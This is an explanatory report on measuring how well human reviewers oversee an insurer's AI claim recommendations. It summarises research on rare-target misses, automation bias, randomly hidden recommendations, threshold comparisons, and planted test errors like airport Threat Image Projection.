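Experiments on visual search suggest that a target's rarity itself changes how people look for it. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches of mammograms, skin lesions, X-rayed bags and driving scenes.

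Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons between rare targets (1–30% of trials) and common ones (40–60%) from 29 publications. On average, rarity raised people's thresholds for reporting a target by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and had no consistent effect on their sensitivity. A leading explanation is that people demand more evidence before they call something a target and also stop searching sooner. The true effect may be smaller than this average, because small studies tended to report larger effects and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

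The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. In the laboratory, all six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in normal work.

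The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient's care depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory. But people who know they are being tested may try harder, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

Airport screeners show a similar pattern. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected more of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

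People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the AI overlooks the slow-leak exclusion in one claim in a thousand, a reviewer sees two or three such mistakes a year. She may miss most of them even if she is good at catching more common errors.

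### Where the effect weakens or disappears

Not every study has found the effect. In a large 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Their later analysis of the same data did find changes in the radiologists' confidence, which would fit a shift in threshold.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff tested whether people miss rare targets because they overlook them or because they answer too quickly. Twenty people searched for tools among other objects. Ten of them could not change their answers, and they missed 10% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 4%, 10% and 10% at the same three rates, and these differences were not statistically significant. With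 only ten people per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that people still often missed some types of rare target when they could correct themselves. Even so, if an insurer's reviewers work through claims in seconds, an undo button might help them correct some of their errors.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave people feedback on their accuracy after every trial. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Some experiments found no shift without feedback, and in some classification tasks people began to count more things as targets when real ones became rare. Claims reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was right, which suggests that laboratory results may overstate the shift among them.

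However, people who know that targets are rare may miss them even without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students got no feedback during the main part, but the researchers told them what share of the cells was cancerous. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. A reviewer who knows that the AI is right 98% of the time similarly expects errors to be rare.

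Wandering attention may also help explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches for rare and common targets among 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to reduce such misses, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

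No participant in these experiments had to compare a recommendation with a policy and a plumber's report. The results make it plausible that reviewers miss more errors as the AI improves, but the insurer can't use them to estimate the size of the effect.

### The auditor faces the same rarity

An auditor who re-reads approved claims is also looking for rare errors, so the audit can fail in the same way as the review. Suppose he re-reads all 2,440 of the careful reviewer's approvals, 15 of which contain an AI error she missed. If he is exactly as good as she is, he finds 10 or 11 of the 15 and wrongly objects to about 24 correct approvals. He would report about 35 missed errors, though most of those approvals were correct. Counting the 35 errors she caught, he would calculate her catch rate as 50% instead of 70%.

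Adding more readers doesn't necessarily help. In the blood cell experiment, Epping and colleagues combined the answers of seven randomly chosen students by majority vote. In most conditions the majority made fewer mistakes than a typical individual, but when only 10% of the cells were cancerous it missed even more of them. If each person detects a target with probability p, and people make their mistakes independently, a majority of three detects it with probability

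p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Two or three hurried auditors could therefore agree that a bad approval was fine. The insurer should have someone investigate every disagreement thoroughly, which is affordable for 35 claims, and give auditors more time per file than reviewers had.

### The escalation rule changes the base rate

The AI error rate among escalated claims depends partly on which claims the insurer chooses to escalate. Suppose the 40 reviewers' 100,000 claims contain 2,000 AI errors, a rate of 2%. If the insurer also escalates 100,000 safer claims with an error rate of 0.5%, the rate in the queue falls to 1.25%. If it instead escalates only the riskiest 25,000 of the original claims, and these contain 1,500 of the errors, the rate rises to 6%. The table shows how the careful reviewer's figures would change if her catch rate and false override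 rate stayed the same.

| Escalation rule | AI error rate | Override rate | Share of her rejections that are right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1.25% | 1.9% | 47% | 98.6% |
| Original | 2% | 2.4% | 59% | 98.4% |
| Narrow | 6% | 5.1% | 82% | 97.3% |

The careful reviewer appears less accurate in the narrow queue, although she works in the same way and prevents more errors per claim. A rubber-stamper in the wide queue would have a final accuracy of 98.6%, slightly better than the careful reviewer in the original queue. A ranking that mixed the two queues would therefore place the rubber-stamper above her.

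Base rates differ even more between organisations. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, assumes that 80% of the cases an AI flags contain a real error, so a reviewer should reject about one in five flags. If reviewers at the insurer rejected the same share, at least nine-tenths of their rejections would be mistakes.

A change of AI can alter the queue in the same way, even if the old and new systems are about equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other needed 29.6%. Reviewers of the two systems would therefore have different workloads and would probably see different proportions of errors.

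Converting override rates into catch rates solves only part of the problem. Errors in a narrow queue may be harder or easier to spot than those in a wide one, and reviewers may adapt to a change in how often the AI errs. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a general finding that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, though by less than the improvement justifies. Comparing reviewers only within one queue and one version of the AI avoids these problems but leaves fewer known errors for each comparison.

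## How can randomising what the reviewer sees reveal deference to the AI?

The insurer can hide the AI's recommendation on randomly chosen claims to distinguish reviewers who defer to the AI from those who independently agree with it. The AI still makes a recommendation for these claims and the system stores it, but the reviewer decides from the file alone. Because the claims are chosen at random, any systematic difference in how often reviewers agree with the AI on claims with and without a visible recommendation must come from seeing it.

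### Measuring influence

The AI's influence is the difference between two rates of agreement with its recommendation:

influence = agreement rate when shown − agreement rate when hidden

If reviewers' decisions match the AI's recommendation in 97% of cases where they see it and 92% of cases where they don't, seeing the recommendation raises agreement by 5 percentage points.

Influence does harm only when the recommendation is wrong, so the insurer should calculate it separately for correct and wrong recommendations. For example, suppose the AI recommends paying 200 claims for slow leaks that the policy excludes. Reviewers pay 70 of the 100 claims where they see the recommendation and 30 of the 100 where it is hidden. The influence is 40 percentage points, and the 30 wrong payments made without seeing the recommendation show that some reviewers don't know or don't apply the exclusion. If reviewers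 paid 70 in both groups, the AI would have no influence, and the insurer should teach reviewers the policy rather than warn them about deference.

For decisions with two possible outcomes, the two influences determine whether showing the recommendation makes decisions more accurate:

change in accuracy = (1 − AI error rate) × influence on correct recommendations − AI error rate × influence on wrong recommendations

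Influence on wrong recommendations can come from automation bias as well as from rubber-stamping.

### A judge who saw the assessment in half the cases

Researchers used this design in a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there either requires cash bail or releases the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool, uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. Raji and Liu (2025) report in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part, and that the judge saw the assessment in even-numbered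 cases.

The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation, using the case counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in a 2024 version of the paper.

| Recommendation | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 8.3 points |
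| All | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 5.6 points |

The overall influence is unlikely to be due to chance (its standard error is 2.0 points), but the difference between the two kinds of recommendation could be. The judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail, which is far from rubber-stamping. Because the judge moved towards the recommendations in both directions, the share of people who had to post bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, and an auditor who compared only bail rates would have missed the influence.

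To find out whether the influence did harm, the researchers needed to know which decisions were mistakes. They counted it as a mistake to release someone who then committed a new crime, or to require bail from someone who would not have committed one if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because the judge didn't release those people on a signature bond. This is the selective labels problem.

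Randomisation lets the researchers calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing the total in either group. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 700 would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. The researchers don't know the number 700, but they know it should be about the same in both groups. They see 560 people released who commit no new crime in the hidden group, and 580 in the shown group. The shown group must therefore have 20 fewer cases of unnecessary bail, 120 rather than 140. The method assumes that showing the assessment affects people only through the judge's decision, so a judge who told defendants about their scores could invalidate it.

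The judge agreed with the recommendations more often, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the overall error rate, in unnecessary bail or in releases followed by a new crime. This may be partly because the recommendations were often wrong. Raji and Liu found them about 54% accurate when compared with recorded outcomes, although those outcomes partly depend on the judge's decisions. At that accuracy, following more of the recommendations does about as much harm as good.

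These results cover one judge and the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method rather than as final ones. The researchers also define a mistake without accounting for other reasons a judge may have for requiring bail.

### Trials in which influence helped

Two trials in child protection had better results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills randomly gave workers access to an algorithm while they decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and to fewer later reports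 of maltreatment. It changed little for children at lower risk.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also report that judges often override the scores and that there is little evidence on when overriding them improves decisions. An insurer that found the AI's recommendations had a large influence on its reviewers would therefore have to find out which recommendations were wrong before treating that influence as a problem.

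### The same applicant with a different score

Researchers can also show everyone a score but randomly vary which one. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) did this with 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university. They built two models that used the same kinds of information and predicted admission about equally well, but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had produced it.

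The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%. For each of them, the officers were randomly shown either the higher or the lower score. About 4.4% of applicants got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. Larger differences between the two scores didn't produce consistently larger effects.

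Applicants with high scores did get in far more often than those with low scores, probably in large part because the models scored highly the same things the officers valued in an application. Without the experiment, this pattern could have looked like deference.

Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. An effect of that size would be about a quarter of these applicants' 4% chance of admission, so a lucky score could still give a moderate advantage.

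The result also doesn't show that the officers were checking the scores. Lee and colleagues note that the officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or may have used them but ignored small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject. The insurer's reviewers get a recommendation, so they may respond differently.

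### The same mark with a different label

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) kept the advice the same and changed only its supposed source. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to grade a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half read that an AI had. The mark was always wrong, as the work deserved an 8 in the harsh version and a 2 in the lenient version. The teachers had a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark.

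With the harsh mark, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they believed the harsh mark came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they believed it came from an AI. That is a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. With the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference, although the estimate was imprecise.

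The experiment measures only the additional deference that the AI label causes, so people who deferred completely to both colleagues and AI would show no effect. Teachers' marks were still well over a point from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, so seeing any earlier mark may have affected them more than its source did. A third group that saw no earlier mark would have shown the total influence of seeing one.

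It isn't clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how competent teachers thought the AI was, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both versions. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded. No real student's grade was at stake, and the teachers didn't face the ambiguity and fatigue of ordinary marking.

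The result gives the insurer a reason to calculate the AI's influence separately for recommendations to pay and to refuse. If reviewers find a strict recommendation more credible, they may be more likely to miss a wrongful refusal than a wrongful payment.

### A software fault in a child-welfare score

Sometimes wrong advice reaches people by accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-welfare hotline workers, who decide whether the county should investigate, a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the system marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a fault had fed some wrong information into the scores.

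De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Workers sent 66% of all calls marked "mandatory" for investigation, but only 57% of those that the correct score would not have marked. Workers also noticed many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. If workers had followed the displayed score blindly, these rates would have been the same.

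The workers evidently got useful information elsewhere. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct facts. They had also done the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether workers who started later would do as well.

The study doesn't measure the AI's influence, however, because there was no comparison group without a score. Workers investigated 57% of the wrongly marked calls, but nobody knows how many they would have investigated without the mark. The researchers couldn't estimate this from older calls because they couldn't reproduce the fault. The fault also didn't affect families at random, so the affected families may have differed from others. A "wrong" score here is one the software miscalculated, and the correct score could still have been a poor prediction.

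### Comparing cases just above and below a threshold

Many systems turn a score into a recommendation at a fixed threshold, so researchers can compare reviewers' decisions on cases just below and just above it. Suppose the insurer's AI recommends refusal whenever it puts the chance that a claim is excluded at 50% or more. Claims at 49% and 51% are nearly identical, but the reviewer sees "pay" on one and "refuse" on the other. If reviewers refuse 40% of the claims just below the threshold and 65% of those just above it, the recommendation probably caused the 25-point jump. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, or a "fuzzy" one when crossing the threshold makes a decision more likely without determining it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that organisations don't always keep the original scores, so researchers may have to collect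 extra data.

The 25 points aren't directly comparable with the influence measure. Both groups of reviewers saw a recommendation, so the figure combines how far "refuse" moved reviewers towards refusal with how far "pay" moved them towards payment.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky bail judges who received a recommendation to be lenient in some cases but not in others. For cases near the margin, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's results suggest that a recommendation can inform a decision and also change its consequences for the judge, who may expect more blame if a release against advice goes badly. The insurer's reviewers may likewise follow an AI recommendation they don't find convincing because they'd have to defend rejecting it. The estimate would also include the effect of any rule that applies at the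 same threshold, such as Allegheny's requirement for a supervisor's approval.

The more serious limitation for the insurer is that a threshold comparison covers only claims the AI is unsure about. Reviewers may behave differently when it is confident. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight overall but put in less effort when the AI was confident. If claims reviewers do the same, they could examine borderline claims properly and still approve the AI's confident mistakes.

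### When one case affects the next

All these comparisons are simplest to interpret if a reviewer's decision on one claim doesn't depend on what she saw on earlier ones, but that is often doubtful. A reviewer who learns from the AI's recommendations to look for a particular exclusion will also look for it when the recommendation is hidden. The hidden claims then show how someone used to the AI works without it, not how she would work if the insurer had never installed it. Decisions can also affect each other when capacity is limited. Allegheny investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it had no capacity for more, so investigating one family could mean not investigating another.

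Raji and Liu argue that the design of a trial can itself change how people respond to advice. They model a judge who becomes more likely to follow recommendations as she sees them in a larger share of her cases:

chance of following a conflicting recommendation = baseline + sensitivity × share of cases with advice

Suppose a reviewer has a baseline of 30% and a sensitivity of 40 points. She follows 50% of the recommendations she would otherwise reject if she sees recommendations on half of her claims, and 70% if she sees them on every claim. A trial that hides half of the recommendations would therefore underestimate the AI's influence in ordinary work. If the trial hides only 10%, she follows 66%, which is much closer to 70%.

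The bias can also go the other way. In another of their models, a judge can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings and ignores more of them as they become more frequent, so a trial with advice in only half the cases would overestimate the advice's influence. In a third model, the judge loses trust in the algorithm as she sees it make more mistakes. Raji and Liu applied these models to the Dane County data and found that, for some groups of defendants, the estimated effect could change by a factor of up to ten. But these were simulations that assumed judges behave as the models describe, so they show only how large the problem could be.

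An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no significant evidence that the assessments in previous cases affected the judge's later decisions. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not detect a response to the share of cases with advice, because it compared different orders of cases while keeping that share at one half.

They recommend randomising by decision-maker as well as by case. The insurer could show the AI's recommendations on every claim to some reviewers, on half the claims to others and on none to the rest, then compare the groups. This would test whether the share of claims shown with a recommendation affects how reviewers decide. But with only 40 reviewers, differences between people would make this comparison much less precise than comparing claims handled by the same reviewer.

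Reviewers will also notice when a recommendation is missing. They may guess that they are being tested and read those files with unusual care, which would make showing recommendations look more harmful than it is. The insurer can reduce this problem by making claims without a recommendation a permanent, routine part of the work. It must also hide anything else that reveals the recommendation. If the AI's summary describes a "sudden pipe burst, covered under section 4", reviewers can still infer the recommendation after the word "pay" is removed from the top of the screen.

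### What an organisation can fairly hide or change

The most direct experiment would deliberately give reviewers false recommendations on real claims, but this could deprive a homeowner of money she is owed under her policy. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it would have been unethical to create Allegheny's wrong scores for a randomised trial, and Lee and colleagues reject deliberately showing officers a less favourable score than the applicant would otherwise have received. Planting a wrong recommendation can be acceptable only if someone is certain to correct the decision before it takes effect.

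Hiding the recommendation is safer because the reviewer receives no false information, but it can still cause harm. Grimon and Mills's results imply that children would have suffered more injuries when workers decided without the algorithm. The trial was justified because nobody could be sure of that beforehand. An organisation that already has good evidence that its AI prevents serious harm needs stronger grounds for hiding the advice, or another way to protect the people affected.

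Lee and colleagues' use of two equally defensible models would also suit the insurer well. Suppose two versions of its AI are each wrong on 2% of claims, but on different ones. If each claim has one right answer, the versions would disagree on 4% of claims, or 4,000 a year, and one of them would be wrong each time. If the insurer chose at random which recommendation to show, reviewers would see the wrong one about 2,000 times, no more often than with either version alone. The insurer could then compare reviewers' accuracy on these claims when they saw the right recommendation and when they saw the wrong one, and the reviewers would notice nothing unusual.

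The two versions would share many mistakes, and this comparison can't include claims that both get wrong. The method also leaves some ethical concerns. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that applicants whose displayed score was the lower of the two "bore a real consequence of the design", even though they found no detectable effect on admissions overall.

### Hiding 10% of the insurer's recommendations

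Suppose the insurer hides the AI's recommendation on a random 10% of its 100,000 escalated claims for a year. Each reviewer gets 250 such claims, about one per working day. The AI is wrong on about 200 of the 10,000 claims with hidden recommendations and 1,800 of the other 90,000. The table gives invented results for all 40 reviewers combined.

| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden | Difference |
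|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct recommendations | 98% | 94% | 4 points |
| Agreement with wrong recommendations | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Agreement overall | 96.8% | 92.4% | 4.4 points |
| Final accuracy | 97.2% | 93.8% | 3.4 points |

The reviewers defer to the AI to a harmful extent. They accept 40% of its mistakes when they see its recommendation, but make the same mistakes only 15% of the time when they don't. With this many claims, the margin of error on this 25-point difference is about 5 or 6 points. The overall influence of 4.4 points doesn't reveal the harm, because nearly all of it comes from correct recommendations, which are 49 times as common as wrong ones.

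Hiding every recommendation would still be a bad idea. Across 100,000 claims, the recommendations cause reviewers to miss about 500 AI errors but prevent about 3,900 of the reviewers' own mistakes. The insurer should look for a way to reduce the missed errors while keeping that benefit, such as hiding recommendations only on the types of claim where the AI often errs.

To complete the whole table, the insurer would need to know the right answer to every claim, or at least to a large random sample. But it can estimate the 500 missed errors by investigating only the claims on which the reviewer and the AI disagreed, using the same reasoning as in the bail trial. In the hidden group, the reviewer is right in 170 of the 758 disagreements, which amounts to 1.7% of all hidden claims. In the shown group, the reviewer is right in 1,080 of the 2,844 disagreements, which amounts to 1.2% of all shown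 claims. Since the AI should be wrong equally often in both groups, the difference of 0.5 percentage points, or 500 per 100,000 claims, must consist of errors that reviewers missed because they saw the recommendation. This shortcut gives a wider margin of error, from about 240 to 760.

Investigating disagreements also protects the homeowners. Without a recommendation, reviewers would get about 620 of the 10,000 hidden claims wrong. The insurer can correct 588 of these mistakes if it compares each decision with the stored recommendation and has someone settle the disagreements before it writes to the homeowner. The remaining 30 or so would be claims on which the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake. The homeowners in the experiment would then receive more accurate decisions than everyone else, and the insurer would do about 15 extra investigations a week.

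The same experiment provides very little information about any one reviewer, because the 250 claims she reviews with the AI's recommendation hidden contain only about five AI errors. If she behaves like the group, the estimated influence of wrong recommendations on her is 25 points with a margin of error of about 34, which is compatible with no deference and with more than twice the group's level. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation she sees would stand out, but her override rate of zero would already identify her without the experiment.

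Hiding half of the recommendations would still leave a margin of about 24 points for a single reviewer, and she would no longer be working under normal conditions. The insurer would learn more by pooling data across a team, a type of claim or all recommendations to refuse. A team of ten reviewers has about 50 AI errors among the claims whose recommendations are hidden, which reduces the margin to about 11 points.

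## What do planted errors and blind second reviews add?

The experiment with hidden recommendations gives the insurer only about five AI errors by which to judge each reviewer. The insurer can learn more about a reviewer by planting test claims, with recommendations it knows to be wrong, among her real claims. It can also have a second person decide a sample of her real claims without seeing the AI's recommendation or her decision, and investigate whenever the two disagree.

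### Building a planted error

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its reviewers notice slow leaks. Its auditors take a closed claim for a burst pipe, which the AI correctly recommended paying, and change the names and dates. They add a plumber's report that the pipe had dripped for months, but leave the recommendation to pay unchanged. Two coverage experts then decide the claim without knowing what the auditors changed. The insurer uses the claim as a test only if both experts refuse it because of the leak.

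Switching only the recommendation from "pay" to "refuse" would take less work, but the AI's summary would still support payment, so reviewers could spot the contradiction without opening the file. The auditors can also reuse real AI errors that came to light later. These are realistic, but they would be mostly wrongful refusals, because homeowners complain about those far more often than about payments they shouldn't have received.

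The auditors should also plant equally artificial claims with correct recommendations. Otherwise, a reviewer who recognises an invented homeowner will know that the recommendation is wrong. These claims also let the auditors measure the false override rate under the same conditions. The auditors can give every reviewer the same planted claims in a different order so that nobody gets an easier set, but colleagues may warn each other about them.

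Careful reviewers are the most likely to spot a planted claim, because they may phone the plumber named in it. Someone on the audit team has to answer these calls, and the auditors should record the reviewer's question as a sign of real review. The payment system must hold every planted claim whatever the reviewer decides, and only the auditors should be able to see the hold. The insurer can tell its staff that it plants claims without telling them which ones.

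The auditors count a catch only if the reviewer rejects the recommendation because of the planted fault. For example, if the planted fault involves a slow leak, a reviewer who refuses the claim over a blurred photograph hasn't caught it. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has an observed catch rate of 70%, but her true rate could be from about 46% to 88%.

### Threat Image Projection at airports

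Most airports worldwide run a test of this kind, called Threat Image Projection (TIP). Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, the screener sees a message when she detects a projected threat or fails to do so within a set time. She sees a different message if she raises an alarm when the software has projected nothing. The message after a detection appears immediately, so no one has to search the bag for a projected weapon.

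Airports adopted the system widely before they knew how well it measured performance. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, describes the reliability and validity of the data as poorly researched. Records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners over four years, help to fill that gap. Screeners' detection rates on projected threats predicted their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that the projected threats measure something relevant to the job.

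Measuring one screener took many tests, however. About 100 projected threats per person gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the threats were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Reliability here is roughly the correlation you would expect between screeners' scores on two equivalent sets of tests. It changes with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

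new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the original reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the old one. The table applies this to the insurer, on the assumption that its reviewers differ from one another as much as those screeners did. Each reviewer also gets an equal number of planted claims with correct recommendations.

| Planted errors per reviewer per year | Share of her recommendations that are wrong | Margin of error if she catches 60% | Reliability |
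|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8% | 21 points | 0.32 |
| 50 | 3.8% | 14 points | 0.54 |
| 100 | 5.6% | 10 points | 0.70 |

The earlier calculation showed that 20 planted errors are enough to tell a reviewer who catches 70% of them from one who catches 40%. But a ranking of all 40 reviewers on 20 errors each would be mostly noise.

Another weakness is that some test images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a representative sample. The screeners saw visual artifacts in 24% of the images and unrealistic scenarios in 26%, and 34% had at least one of these problems. The researchers conclude that threat image projection still serves its purpose, since the screeners found about two-thirds of the images realistic.

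A similar share of clumsy test claims would considerably distort the insurer's results. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of realistic errors and another catches 40%, but a third of the planted errors are so obvious that both reviewers catch them all. Their scores would be 80% and 60%. Both would look better than they are, and the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 20. The auditors can check for this by comparing the group's catch rate on planted errors with its catch rate on real ones. The insurer can estimate the rate for real errors by investigating a large random sample of ordinary claims.

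### Whether planting makes reviewers more alert

Airports use threat image projection (TIP) partly because projected threats make targets less rare, which keeps screeners attentive. This effect is a problem for an auditor who wants to know how a reviewer works on an ordinary day, because planted errors may make the reviewer more careful than usual.

With 100 planted errors and 100 correct planted claims, a reviewer sees 17 correct recommendations for every wrong one instead of 49. If missed errors and wrong rejections are equally bad, she should reject a recommendation on about a third of the evidence she needed before. She would then catch a larger share of errors even if she read no more carefully, but she would also reject more correct recommendations on real claims.

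The insurer can test whether planted errors make reviewers more alert by giving 20 randomly chosen reviewers few planted errors and the other 20 many. Both groups should receive about the same number of real AI errors. If the group given many has clearly more upheld rejections on real claims, the planted errors have probably made its members catch more. The added alertness may be worthwhile, but the insurer then has to keep planting errors to preserve it, and it can't treat the measured catch rate as the rate reviewers would achieve without planted errors.

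Frequent errors don't always make people distrust AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. That 30% error rate is fifteen times the insurer's. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

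### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. The researchers call all 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

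The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block, then better than the AI but worse than people working without it in the later blocks. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the share of wrong recommendations they caught there. Guessing would have caught 50%.

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported it. An insurer therefore can't assume that its reviewers will report the problem if an update makes the AI less reliable.

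Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they judged each recording. The others had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. This procedure, a form of cognitive forcing, is often proposed to prevent automation bias, but there was no sign that it helped here. In the last block, 52% of final answers were right among participants who judged first, compared with 65% among those who saw the recommendation first. That gap could be due to chance.

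The participants' first answers didn't become significantly less accurate from block to block, so fatigue or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline in the final answers. Participants had often reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that participants doubted themselves when the AI disagreed with them because they had read that it was so accurate.

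In the experiment, the AI's performance collapsed within just 40 recordings, it got worse in the same steps for everyone, and the participants had no patient to examine. The last block is hard to interpret because the mismatched traces may have confused people as well as warned them. A claims reviewer who has worked with a reliable AI for two years might trust it more than these participants did, or might know its usual output well enough to notice a change.

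The insurer should have reviewers record a decision on a random sample of claims before the AI's recommendation appears, and should store that first answer. It can then see when reviewers abandoned a correct decision, and can send a claim to another person whenever the reviewer changes their decision to match the AI's recommendation.

### Checking an answer that you already know

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether more time and better research tools help reviewers. It reports two studies of scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. Participants answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

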